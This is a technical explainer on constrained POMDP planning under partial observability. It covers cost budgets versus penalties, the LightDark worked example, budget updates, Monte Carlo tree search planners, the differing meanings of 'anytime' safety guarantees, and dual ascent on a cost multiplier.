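# Safe planning under partial observability: constraints that hold at every step and constraints that hold only in the limit

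## Planning with a cost budget when the state is hidden

Safe planning under partial observability means choosing a sequence of actions for a machine that cannot see exactly what situation it is in, when some of those actions can do damage. In the usual formulation, reward measures progress on the task, and cost measures damage, risk or the use of something scarce. The planner has to collect as much reward as it can while keeping the total cost under a fixed budget.

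This kind of planning has varied applications. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) mentions a rover that must reach a destination within an energy budget. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of search and rescue drones that should find as many targets as possible while avoiding threats. *Constrained Hierarchical Monte Carlo Belief-State Planning* (Jamgochian, Buurmeijer and colleagues, 2023) plans the injection of carbon dioxide into underground rock of uncertain shape, where the cost is leakage.

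### The model

Most of this work starts from the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step the world is in some state s, which the agent cannot see. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a). The state changes to s′ with probability T(s, a, s′), and a sensor returns an observation o with probability Z(s′, a, o). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

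The agent has only its history to go on, meaning the actions it has taken and the observations it has received. From the history it can compute a belief b, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. Bayes' rule gives the new belief after each action and observation:

b′(s′) ∝ Z(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum on the right predicts the new belief from the old belief and the action. The factor Z corrects this prediction by raising the weight of states that make the actual observation likely and lowering the rest. The sign ∝ means that the agent rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one. *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2017) explains that the belief holds everything in the history that is useful for maximising reward, so one can treat any POMDP as a fully visible problem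 whose "states" are beliefs.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every belief or history. Two numbers describe how good it is from a starting belief b₀:

V_R(b₀) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(bₜ, aₜ) ]

V_C(b₀) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(bₜ, aₜ) ]

The first is the reward value and the second is the cost value. R(b, a) and C(b, a) are the average reward and cost of action a over the states in the belief, and E averages over all random outcomes. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, which keeps an infinite sum finite. At γ = 0.95, a reward or cost 14 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one.

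A constrained POMDP adds a nonnegative cost function C and a budget ĉ. The problem is to find the policy with the largest V_R(b₀) among those with V_C(b₀) ≤ ĉ. There can be several kinds of cost, each with its own budget, but one is enough to illustrate the problem.

That inequality limits only the average cost, so a single run's cost can far exceed ĉ even when the policy satisfies the constraint. It also applies only at the starting belief.

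### Constrained LightDark

Researchers have tested several planners on a toy problem in which a robot moves along a line. In the version without a budget, which Sunberg and Kochenderfer used, the robot has to stop at the origin, but its position sensor works well only in a "light" region around 10. The sensor noise has a standard deviation equal to the robot's distance from 10.

In the constrained version described by Jamgochian and colleagues, the robot's starting position follows a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The robot can move by ±1, ±5 or ±10, or take action 0, which declares that it has arrived. Declaring arrival inside the goal region, from −1 to 1, earns 100 points, and declaring it anywhere else loses 100. Each step reduces the reward by one point. Each step spent above position 12 also adds 1 to a separate cost, which has a budget of 0.1. *Addressing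 Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, 2024) uses a discount factor of 0.95 in its tests.

Heading straight for the goal loses points on average. The starting belief puts only about 24% on the goal region. Two moves of −1 centre the belief on zero and raise this to 38% if the robot ignores its sensor. With 100 points for success and −100 for failure, a 38% chance of success gives an average loss of about 23 points. Taking a reading at the starting point hardly helps, because the sensor's standard deviation at position 2 is 8. Combining that reading with the starting belief reduces the belief's standard deviation only from 2 to roughly 1.94.

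So the robot has to move away from the goal, towards the light, and come back once it has located itself. *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (2022) reports that the best planners in the unconstrained problem follow roughly this plan. In the constrained version, this plan is risky because the light at 10 is very close to the costly region at 12, and the robot starts with a poor estimate of its position.

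For the first move, assume that the position shifts by exactly the move's stated size, as in the original problem, and that the cost is incurred on landing. After +10 the belief is N(12, 2²). Half of it lies above 12, so the expected cost of this one step is 0.5, five times the whole budget. After +5 the belief is N(7, 2²), and the robot is above 12 only if it started above 7, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the initial mean. The probability of that is about 0.6%, so the expected cost is 0.006.

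Stocco and colleagues accordingly call +5 the largest safe first step towards the light, where "safe" means within the cost budget of 0.1. The robot still runs a risk of about one in 160. A jump of +7 would also have stayed within the budget if it had been available, but it would have left little for the rest of the trip.

### Why a budget is different from a penalty

One shortcut is to drop the budget and subtract cost from reward at a fixed rate λ. The planner then maximises V_R − λV_C, which any ordinary POMDP method can do.

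Suppose LightDark had a penalty of 10 points for each step spent above 12. Opening with +10 has a 50% chance of landing in that forbidden region, so it would lose 5 points on average. Reaching the goal one step sooner is worth up to about 6 points, because it avoids the one-point deduction for the step and the 5% that discounting takes off the 100-point reward. The jump can therefore be worth taking if it saves even one step. Doubling the reward would make the jump more attractive, although the region above 12 would be exactly as dangerous as before. The budget of 0.1 rules out the jump in either case.

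Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make this argument for deep learning, and most of it carries over. A penalty coefficient sets the exchange rate between cost and performance, but the requirement specifies a level of cost. Finding a coefficient that produces the right level takes trial and error, and each trial requires solving the whole problem. In an example where a neural network had to drop half its parameters, a bisection search had to solve the penalised problem seven times. The results can also be sensitive to the coefficient. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports a simulated walking task, Ant-Circle, in which a penalty of 1 produced policies with massive costs and a penalty of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward.

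Penalty coefficients can be hard to tune, and sometimes no coefficient works. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin(x) ≤ ε, with ε between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin(ε), where the constraint is just met. Replacing the constraint with a penalty changes the objective to cos(x) + c·sin(x). This function is concave on the interval, so its minimum is always at an endpoint and never at arcsin(ε). For c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, which violates the constraint, and for c above 1 it is at 0, which meets the constraint but makes cos(x) larger than necessary.

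Only some of this applies to constrained POMDPs, because a policy may choose between plans at random. For example, suppose the budget is 0.1 and there are two plans, a bold one with reward 10 and cost 1, and a cautious one with reward 0 and cost 0. The best policy chooses the bold plan 10% of the time, for an average reward of 1 and an average cost of exactly 0.1. The best policy for a constrained POMDP may therefore have to be random, whereas an ordinary POMDP always has a deterministic optimal policy. Mixing plans makes the combinations of reward and cost between them achievable. Lee and colleagues show that there is then always some weight λ at which the optimal value of the penalised problem, plus λĉ, equals the optimal value of the constrained problem.

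In the example, that weight is 10. The bold plan scores higher at any weight below 10, and the cautious plan scores higher at any weight above it. At exactly 10, both plans and every mixture of them score zero, so a policy whose cost is ten times the budget ties with the one that complies. One would need to know the weight beforehand and would still have to pick the right mixture.

The same thing happens when the agent can see the full state. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent patrols two regions joined by a passage and must spend at least a third of its time in each. The agent can meet both requirements by tossing a fair coin at every choice, but no fixed weighting of the rewards for visiting the regions guarantees a policy that meets them.

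A penalty is still the right choice when the cost is a soft preference, because it sets an exchange rate between cost and reward, and we would accept more cost for enough reward. Ramirez and colleagues make the same point.

### The budget left after each step

A planner that chooses one action at a time needs to know how much budget remains. The rule follows from splitting the cost value into the present step and everything after it:

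V_C(b₀) = C(b₀, a₀) + γ · E[ V_C(b₁) ]

If the left side may not exceed ĉ, then the average future cost E[V_C(b₁)] may not exceed (ĉ − C(b₀, a₀))/γ. So the update is to subtract the expected cost of the step and divide by the discount factor:

ĉ′ = (ĉ − C(b, a)) / γ

The division is needed because the planner restarts discounting at every step. A cost incurred at the next step is weighted at 95% now but at 100% once that step arrives, so the budget must be divided by 0.95 to cover the same costs.

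The table shows a LightDark robot that moves slowly towards the light and ignores its sensor, so the standard deviation of its belief stays at 2.

| Move | Mean position afterwards | Chance of being above 12 | Remaining budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | 2 | about 0 | 0.100 |
| +5 | 7 | 0.6% | 0.099 |
| +1 | 8 | 2.3% | 0.080 |
| +1 | 9 | 6.7% | 0.014 |
| +1 | 10 | 15.9% | −0.152 |

A blind robot can therefore bring its average position up to 9 and stay just within budget, but 10 would exceed it. To get closer, it has to use the readings it collects on the way, which become more accurate as it approaches, and turn back when they suggest that it is already too far along. The robot needs these readings both to find the goal and to stay within budget while it moves to where they are more accurate.

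Unspent budget grows over time. If the robot incurs no cost, its allowance after n steps is 0.1/0.95ⁿ, which passes 1 after 45 steps. The robot could then step above 12 with certainty and still satisfy the original constraint, because a cost of 1 at step 45 counts for slightly less than 0.1 at the start. A discounted budget of 0.1 therefore restricts crossings in the distant future less than a 10% limit on the chance of ever crossing the line would.

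The planner subtracts the expected cost under its belief, not the cost actually incurred. After the +5 opening, it deducts 0.006 whether or not the robot is above 12, since the robot can't tell. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), by contrast, deals with AI agents whose costs are steps, tokens or calls to outside software. These can be counted exactly, so after each turn the system subtracts the realised cost, without discounting, and writes the remaining budget into the text the agent reads.

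The update rule has two complications. First, the algebra above bounds future cost averaged over all the observations the agent might receive. Applying the same bound after each particular observation is stricter, and Ho and colleagues build a separate problem definition on that difference. Second, plain subtraction can produce a false deficit when a coin toss selects the plan. Suppose the coin selects the bold plan in the bold-or-cautious example, and that plan incurs its whole cost at once. Subtraction leaves 0.1 − 1, a deficit, even though the policy complied with the budget. The algorithm of Lee and colleagues corrects for this by weighting each possible action's cost by its probability, subtracting the total from the budget, and dividing the result by both γ and the probability of the action that was selected. In the example, this leaves exactly zero.

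### Planning by simulated futures

Computing a full policy in advance works only for small problems. Jamgochian and colleagues put the limit of such offline methods for constrained POMDPs at thousands of discrete states, whereas a robot moving along a continuous line has infinitely many. An online planner instead computes only the next action from the current belief, takes it, receives an observation, updates the belief and the budget, and repeats.

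The usual tool is Monte Carlo tree search, which Silver and Veness (2010), in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, adapted to hidden states in an algorithm called POMCP. It builds a tree in which each node stands for a possible future history, and it needs only a simulator that returns a next state, an observation and a reward for any state and action. One simulated future, or search query, runs like this in LightDark:

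1. Draw a possible true position from the belief, say 3.1.
2. Walk down the existing tree. At each node choose an action, let the simulator produce the new position and a sensor reading, and follow the branch for that reading.
3. On reaching a history that the tree does not yet contain, add a node for it.
4. From there play on with some simple default policy, such as random moves. This is called a rollout.
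5. Add up the discounted rewards and fold the total into the running averages at every node along the path.

The second step must balance choosing actions that look good against trying actions the search has barely explored. The common rule is to choose the action with the largest value of Q(h, a) + κ√(log N(h)/N(h, a)), where Q(h, a) is the average return so far for action a at history h, N(h) and N(h, a) count visits, and κ controls the amount of exploration. The second term is large for actions the search has rarely tried and shrinks as it tries them more. When time runs out, POMCP takes the action at the root with the highest average return. Silver and Veness could run hundreds of thousands of these simulations per second.

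Exact Bayesian updates are usually too slow, so planners use a particle filter, which represents the belief as a set of sample states. Silver and Veness's filter simulates the chosen action from randomly picked samples and keeps each resulting state whose simulated observation matches the real one.

With continuous observations, that match never happens because no two readings are identical. Every simulation also opens a new branch, so the tree never grows deeper than one level. The standard fix is progressive widening, which caps the number of branches at a node at about kNᵅ after N visits, so that later simulations have to reuse old branches. With k = 1 and α = ½, a node with 10,000 visits has about 100 branches. Sunberg and Kochenderfer found that this alone is not enough. Each branch still holds a single sample state, so the simulated robot behaves as if its next reading would reveal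 its position exactly, and it has no reason to walk to the light. Their two algorithms weight many samples by how well they fit the observation. In the unconstrained LightDark problem, they scored about 56 and 57 points, compared with −7 for widening alone.

Adding a budget means storing a second average at each node, the estimated cost Q_C(h, a), but it is less clear how the search should use it. A search that maximizes only reward may settle on actions that break the budget. Lee and colleagues point out that forbidding every branch whose estimated cost is over the limit tends to be too restrictive, because a noisy estimate can rule out a good action.

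In LightDark, an early cost estimate can be badly misleading. The +5 opening has a true expected cost of 0.006 for that step. If the rollout then picks uniformly at random from the seven actions, one time in seven it picks +10 and almost certainly lands above 12, and one time in seven it picks +5 and lands above 12 half the time. The second step therefore adds about 0.21 to the estimate, already twice the budget, and later steps can only add more. The best opening move appears to exceed the budget until the search learns to follow it with sensible moves. To address this, Lee and colleagues subtract cost from reward, weighting the cost by a cost multiplier that changes as the search proceeds.

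Silver and Veness prove that the reward estimates converge to the optimal values, given a correct belief, a finite horizon and a suitable κ. The error shrinks like log N/N, where N is the number of visits. In *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*, Kong and Indelman (2026) object that this type of guarantee requires the number of simulations to grow without bound and doesn't cover a search that stops earlier. They change the exploration term and bound the probability that the estimate at the root is off by a given amount after any number of simulations. Their bound is for reward, in problems without a budget.

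## What it means for a constraint to hold at every step or in the limit

Several papers describe their constraints as holding "anytime", but they don't all mean the same thing by it.

Jamgochian and colleagues apply the word "anytime" to search. A robot has limited time to plan before each move, and their planner is meant to stay within budget however many futures it has simulated. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to execution. The agent's accumulated cost must never exceed the budget while it acts, regardless of how long the computer took to find the policy. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to learning. Their algorithm improves a robot's policy over many updates, and every intermediate policy has to meet the constraint.

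"Anytime" also has an ordinary computing sense, describing an algorithm that can still give an answer if you interrupt it. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues) uses the word this way. Its search looks for actions whose estimated probability of failure is below a threshold. If it keeps finding actions above the threshold, it raises the threshold, which never falls below the user's original target. An interrupted search therefore always has an action to return, but that action may be riskier than the user asked for.

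To understand a claim of anytime safety, one therefore has to know which process can stop and what quantity the limit applies to.

### Search, execution and learning

During a search, the LightDark robot stays at its starting point and simulates futures. It risks picking a bad move because its cost estimates are still poor. A search guarantee covers the policy that the planner would follow if it stopped after n queries, for every n.

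An execution guarantee covers every time step of a real run, and it is independent of the search guarantee. Suppose a computer finds a perfect policy overnight by examining every possible future. The robot may then stay within budget at every step, even though stopping the search at midnight would have left it without a usable policy. Conversely, a search may return an action with an acceptable expected cost after a single query, and the robot may still exceed its budget three steps later through bad luck.

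The policy keeps changing during learning, as it does during search, but a learning agent tries out its bad policies on the real system. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) therefore separate algorithms that guarantee safety during training from those that guarantee it only after convergence. They count algorithms that learn from existing recordings as safe during training, because these don't act on the real system while they train.

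*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines safe learning as satisfying the constraint at every iteration with a prescribed confidence. It builds on a method that, given exact values and gradients, keeps every policy within the limit if the initial policy is within it. A real learner has to estimate these values and gradients from trial runs, so Mestres and colleagues prove only that, with high probability, no policy in a given number of updates exceeds the limit by more than a certain margin. More trial runs per update shrink the margin, but not below a level set by any systematic error in the estimates. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) has a stricter target, which is to guarantee a bound on cost at each step of every episode, relative to the cost of a policy known beforehand.

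### What the limit applies to

Even when two papers agree on which process can stop, they may be limiting different quantities. There are four common ones.

**Expected cost from the start.** This is the standard constraint in a constrained POMDP, where cₜ is the cost at step t:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ ĉ

**Expected cost after each history.** Ho and colleagues require the following for every history h that the policy can reach:

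W(h) + γᵗ V_C(b) ≤ ĉ

Here t is the number of steps in h, and b is the belief after those steps. W(h) is the discounted sum of the expected costs C(b, a) along h. A policy is "admissible" if it always satisfies this condition, meaning that the expected future cost fits within the remaining budget.

**Actual cost in every run.** McMahan and Zhu's condition uses real costs and no averages, with B as the budget:

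P( c₁ + … + cₖ ≤ B for every k ) = 1

**Probability of being unsafe.** Moss and colleagues limit the chance that anything goes wrong during the whole run:

P( the agent is in an unsafe state at some step ) ≤ δ

(Their definition also allows particular actions to count as failures.)

One can also limit this probability separately at each belief. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2025) requires every future belief in the plan to put enough probability on safe states. Limiting the risk at each step can still leave a large risk over the whole plan. If the risk is 1% at each of 100 steps, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

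A constraint that applies at every time step can still be a constraint on the average over runs. One formulation in the survey by Wachi and colleagues requires E[cₜ] ≤ ξₜ for each t, where cₜ is the cost at step t and ξₜ is the allowance for that step. If one run in ten has a cost of 10 at step 5 and the others have a cost of 0, the average cost at that step is 1, which satisfies the constraint when ξ₅ = 1.

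The table combines the quantities with the processes. A dash marks a combination that none of these works covers.

| Limit on | Search can stop after any query | Execution can stop at any step | Learning can stop after any update or episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost from the start | Jamgochian and colleagues, if the available options are safe enough | Follows from the limit on the whole run if costs are never negative | Mestres and colleagues, up to a margin |
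| Expected cost after each history | Ho and colleagues, for the tree built so far | Ho and colleagues | – |
| Actual cost in every run | – | McMahan and Zhu | *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, relative to a known policy |
| Probability of being unsafe | Zhitnikov and Indelman, for the tree built so far | Follows from the limit on the whole run | Mestres and colleagues, up to a margin |

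The qualification "for the tree built so far" matters because a finite tree contains only some of the observations the robot might receive. The claim that Ho and colleagues' algorithm has this property comes from Zhitnikov and Indelman.

### Two plans with a budget of 1

Suppose an operator is injecting carbon dioxide underground, and a pressure sensor gives a warning with probability 0.1. The operator plans to keep injecting regardless. A leak with a cost of 10 always follows the warning, and there is no leak without one. The budget is 1, and there is no discounting.

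The expected cost at the start is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the plan is just within budget. Once the warning appears, the operator knows that carrying on has an expected cost of 10, ten times the budget, but the plan is to carry on anyway. A constraint applied only at the start permits this because the 90% of runs without a warning bring the average down.

If the site has no sensor, the chance of a leak is still 10%, but there is no warning and nobody ever detects the leak. Before the dangerous step, the operator has counted no cost and expects a future cost of 1. Afterwards, the operator has counted an expected cost of 1 and expects no more. The total is 1 after every history, so this plan satisfies Ho and colleagues' condition, even though one run in ten has a cost of 10.

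| Quantity | Plan with a warning | Plan without a warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost from the start | 1 | 1 |
| Highest expected cost after any history | 10 | 1 |
| Highest actual cost in any run | 10 | 10 |
| Probability of a leak | 10% | 10% |

Both plans produce the same distribution of costs. They differ only in what the operator knows, and only the expected cost after each history reflects that. That distinction seems right to me as a description of blame, but a limit on actual costs rules out both plans, because the leak does the same damage either way. The operator could comply by stopping when a warning appears, if stopping prevents the leak, but without a warning can comply only by never taking the dangerous step.

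Ho and colleagues' W(h) uses the expected cost at the time of each action, so it would stay at 1 even if the operator later found that a leak had cost 10. A planner that revised past costs after new observations would then put the total at 10 and reject the plan. Nobody detects the leak in this example, so both methods give 1.

### Which limits imply which

A limit after each history implies the limit from the start, because the empty history is one of those histories. A limit on every run also implies it, because if no run has a cost above 1, the average cost can't be above 1 either. The two injection plans show that neither implication works in reverse.

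Whether a limit on every run implies the same limit after each history depends on how the planner counts costs. Suppose the budget is 1 and an action costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent then learns the actual cost, and incurs 1 more only if it was 0. Every run costs exactly 1. But the planner counted the action at its expected cost of 0.5, so when the actual cost is 0, the planner's total is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, which is over budget. The implication holds if the planner corrects past costs as it learns more, or if it always knows what an action will cost.

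Several other relationships hold only when costs are never negative. Wachi and colleagues show that, in this case, limiting the total cost of a run is equivalent to requiring each step's cost to fit within the remaining budget. With negative costs, the final total can be within the limit even if the total exceeded it earlier. McMahan and Zhu give the example of refuelling, which they treat as a negative cost. A trip that burns 50 litres and then takes on 30 has a net consumption of 20, which is less than a 40-litre tank holds, but the car would run out of fuel before it reached the pump. Their formula rules out such trips by applying the limit to the running total at every step.

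When costs are non-negative, a bound on the average also weakly limits the cost of individual runs. If the expected cost is at most ĉ, the chance that a run costs k times ĉ or more is at most 1/k (Markov's inequality). The injection plans reach this bound exactly, with a 10% chance of costing ten times the budget. The inequality gives almost no protection against smaller violations. With a budget of 1, for example, a plan that costs 1.01 in 99% of runs and nothing in the rest meets the constraint, because its average is just below 1.

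*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example of a policy that meets a limit on average damage but exceeds it in many runs. An agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and causes one unit of damage, or go right and finish. If damage must not exceed 5 in any run, the best policy goes left five times and then right. If only expected damage must not exceed 5, the example uses a policy that goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Both policies earn 5 on average, but about a third of the random policy's runs cause more than 5 units of damage, and about 6% cause 15 or more.

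In planning tests too, the average cost can stay within budget while many individual runs exceed it. Stocco and colleagues used a problem called Constrained Tiger, in which an agent can listen for a tiger before opening one of two doors. An existing planner had an average cost of 0.66, within the budget of 0.9, but 59 of its 100 runs went over budget. The planner still met its constraint, which applied only to the average.

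A limit on expected cost can also limit the probability of ever being unsafe. If each unsafe step costs 1 and there is no discounting, this probability is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, by Boole's inequality. Limiting the expected number to 0.1 therefore limits the probability to 10%. The reverse doesn't hold. A robot with a 10% chance of getting stuck in an unsafe place for 50 steps has an expected 5 unsafe steps. With discounting, a limit on expected cost no longer guarantees the same limit on the probability, as LightDark's growing allowance showed.

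All these distinctions disappear when the budget is zero and costs are never negative. An average cost of zero then requires zero cost in every run, apart from events of probability zero. Zhitnikov and Indelman therefore accept a limit on expected cost as sufficient for safety in this special case, where the cost is the probability of being unsafe.

### Guarantees in the limit

Let πₙ be the policy that a planner would follow after n search queries. For expected cost from the start, the two kinds of guarantee are:

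Anytime: V_C(πₙ) ≤ ĉ for every n

In the limit: max(0, V_C(πₙ) − ĉ) → 0 as n → ∞

The limit guarantee means that for any ε > 0, there is some number of queries N after which the planner exceeds the budget by at most ε. The guarantee does not specify N, which could be a thousand or a trillion.

A limit guarantee on its own can't rule out any level of violation in a search of a particular length. If we altered a planner with such a guarantee to pick the most dangerous action available whenever it stops before a million queries, it would keep the same guarantee, because the limit doesn't depend on the first million policies. The same argument works for any other finite number of queries.

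Zhitnikov and Indelman raise this objection to the planner of Lee and colleagues and to its extension in *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (2022). Both planners adjust a cost multiplier during the search and are guaranteed to satisfy the constraint only at convergence, "in infinite time". Stocco and colleagues acknowledge that their version has no anytime safety guarantee either. These planners may still satisfy or nearly satisfy the constraint when they stop early, but the evidence has to come from tests or from a bound on the constraint violation after n queries.

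Learning guarantees often also involve averaging over episodes. Suppose the budget is 1 and the learner alternates between policies with expected costs of 0 and 2. The violations are −1 and +1, so they cancel over each pair of episodes, even though every second policy has an expected cost of twice the budget. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) calls a measure that allows this cancellation "weak regret". In the paper's simulations, a standard algorithm kept swinging above and below the budget while its average violation shrank.

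Their alternative, "strong regret", adds up the violations from only the episodes that violate the constraint, and they prove that for their algorithm it grows more slowly than the number of episodes. For example, if the total violation after K episodes were √K, it would be 100 after 10,000 episodes, or 0.01 per episode. At most 1,000 of those episodes could then exceed the budget by 0.1 or more. This makes most episodes safe but doesn't guarantee that the next one will be.

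Müller and colleagues argue that no algorithm can do better without further assumptions, because an agent that knows neither the costs nor the dynamics can't tell that an action is unsafe until someone tries it. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021) shows that an agent that starts with a strictly safe policy, and knows its cost, can learn with no violations, with high probability. If the agent knows only that such a policy exists, the aim is to bound the total violation. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) notes that doing nothing is a suitable policy in many real applications.

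A margin below the budget also helps when only the final policy has to be safe. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) compares how many learning episodes it takes to find a near-optimal policy that violates the constraint slightly and one that doesn't violate it at all. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the policy with no violation takes H²/ζ² times as many episodes, where H is the length of an episode and ζ measures how much room the constraint leaves. With ten-step episodes and ζ = 1, that is about a hundred times as many.

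## How search with an adjustable cost penalty meets the budget in the limit

Lee and colleagues introduced CC-POMCP (cost-constrained POMCP), to their knowledge the first Monte Carlo tree search planner for constrained POMDPs. It runs POMCP's search on reward minus cost times a multiplier, λ. After each simulation, it raises λ if the current best action is over budget and lowers λ if that action is under budget.

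### The planning problem as a linear program

The method comes from rewriting the problem as a linear program, in which the objective and constraints are weighted sums of the unknowns. Each unknown y(b, a) is a discounted visit frequency, the expected number of times the agent takes action a in belief b, where a visit at step t counts as γᵗ. For example, if γ = 0.95 and the agent has a 50% chance of reaching b at step 2, always takes a there and never comes back, then y(b, a) = 0.95² × 0.5, or about 0.45.

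The program is:

maximise Σ R(b, a) y(b, a)

subject to

Σₐ y(b′, a) = 1[b′ = b₀] + γ Σ T(b′ | b, a) y(b, a) for every belief b′

Σ C(b, a) y(b, a) ≤ ĉ

y(b, a) ≥ 0

T(b′ | b, a) is the probability that action a takes the agent from belief b to belief b′, and 1[b′ = b₀] is 1 for the starting belief and 0 for the rest. The first constraint keeps the frequencies consistent, since an agent can only act in a belief it has reached. *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (Schmalz and Trevizan, 2025) describes a similar program as a flow network, in which one unit of flow enters at the start and the planner routes it through the actions to the goal. In the discounted version, 5% of the flow leaves at each step when γ = 0.95, so the frequencies add up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

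The solution gives a policy in which an agent in belief b takes action a with probability y(b, a) divided by the sum of y(b, a′) over all actions a′. If two actions in the same belief have positive frequencies, the agent chooses between them at random.

Suppose there is a single decision with a budget of 0.25. A risky action has reward 10 and cost 1, and a safe one has reward 4 and cost 0. With only one decision, the frequencies are probabilities. If p is the probability of taking the risky action, the average reward is 4 + 6p and the average cost is p, so the best choice within the budget is p = 0.25, which gives an average reward of 5.5.

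Larger problems usually have infinitely many reachable beliefs, so the program has infinitely many unknowns and no computer can solve it exactly.

### Turning the budget into a price

Every linear program has a companion called its dual. Here the dual has one unknown V(b) for each belief and a single multiplier λ ≥ 0:

minimise V(b₀) + λĉ

subject to V(b) ≥ R(b, a) − λC(b, a) + γ Σ T(b′ | b, a) V(b′) for every b and a

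If we fix λ, what remains is an ordinary POMDP with the "scalarised" reward R − λC, which combines reward and cost into one number. Let V*_λ(b₀) be its optimal value. The whole constrained problem then comes down to finding the λ that minimises

g(λ) = V*_λ(b₀) + λĉ

Minimising g(λ) helps find the highest reward achievable within the budget, because g(λ) is an upper bound on that reward. A policy within the budget has V_C ≤ ĉ, so its reward V_R is at most V_R − λ(V_C − ĉ), which is at most g(λ). A badly chosen λ gives a loose bound, but for linear programs like this one, the lowest bound equals the best achievable reward.

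In the example, g(λ) = max(10 − λ, 4) + 0.25λ. It equals 10 at λ = 0, 7 at λ = 4, 5.5 at λ = 6 and 6 at λ = 8. Its minimum, at λ = 6, equals the best average reward. This multiplier is also the rate at which the best average reward rises with the budget. Raising the budget from 0.25 to 0.35 would raise the best average reward by 6 × 0.1, from 5.5 to 6.1.

Each policy defines a line in λ, V_R − λ(V_C − ĉ), and g(λ) is the maximum of these lines. A maximum of lines is convex, so any local minimum of g is also its global minimum. Each line has slope ĉ − V_C, so to decrease g, the planner should take the best policy for the current λ and add a small positive multiple of its V_C − ĉ to λ. This raises λ when the policy's expected cost exceeds the budget.

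One could therefore solve the constrained problem with the following loop:

1. Find the best policy for the scalarised reward R − λC.
2. Compute its expected cost V_C(b₀).
3. Change λ to λ + αₙ(V_C(b₀) − ĉ), and move it back into an allowed range if it falls outside.

The method is called dual ascent even though λ moves downhill on g. Stocco and colleagues explain that the name comes from the convention of writing the original problem as a minimisation, which makes the dual a maximisation.

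The step sizes αₙ must add up to infinity, so that λ can move as far as necessary, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that λ eventually settles. A step size of 10/n satisfies both conditions. The table applies this step size to the example, starting from λ = 0.

| Update | Step size | λ before | Best action | Cost minus budget | λ after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.00 | 0.00 | risky | +0.75 | 7.50 |
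| 2 | 5.00 | 7.50 | safe | −0.25 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 6.25 | safe | −0.25 | 5.42 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 5.42 | risky | +0.75 | 7.29 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 7.29 | safe | −0.25 | 6.79 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 6.79 | safe | −0.25 | 6.38 |
| 7 | 1.43 | 6.38 | safe | −0.25 | 6.02 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 6.02 | safe | −0.25 | 5.71 |
| 9 | 1.11 | 5.71 | risky | +0.75 | 6.54 |

The multiplier λ converges to 6, but however close it gets, the greedy policy keeps switching between exceeding the budget and being too cautious. At λ = 5.99, the best action is to take the risk every time, which incurs four times the budgeted cost. At λ = 6.01, the best action is to play safe every time, which stays within the budget but earns 4 instead of 5.5.

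The average cost over many updates is much more stable. With a constant step size of 1, the multiplier can settle into a cycle of 5.85, 6.60, 6.35, 6.10 and back to 5.85. The agent then prefers the risky action at one update in four, so the average cost over the cycle is exactly 0.25. But when a planner stops searching and acts, it has to use its current policy, so it still needs a way to produce the right mixture of risky and safe actions.

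### Updating the multiplier during the search

The loop above requires an exact solution of a POMDP on every pass, which is impractical for large problems. *C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) describes CC-POMCP as interleaving the loop's steps at a finer granularity, with one update of λ for every simulated future. The search runs as in POMCP, except that each node keeps separate averages for reward and cost, Q_R and Q_C, and the search favours actions with a large Q_R − λQ_C plus the usual exploration term, weighted by κ.

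After the query, the planner finds the root action a with the highest Q_R − λQ_C, this time without the exploration term. It then changes λ to λ + αₙ(Q_C(h₀, a) − ĉ), where h₀ is the history at the root, and keeps λ within its allowed range.

Keeping separate averages lets the planner rescore every action as soon as λ changes, without running new simulations. But the averages still reflect earlier values of λ, because the average cost of a first action depends on what the simulated agent did afterwards. If λ was near zero for the first thousand queries, the agent largely ignored cost in those simulations, and their results skew the average until later queries outweigh them.

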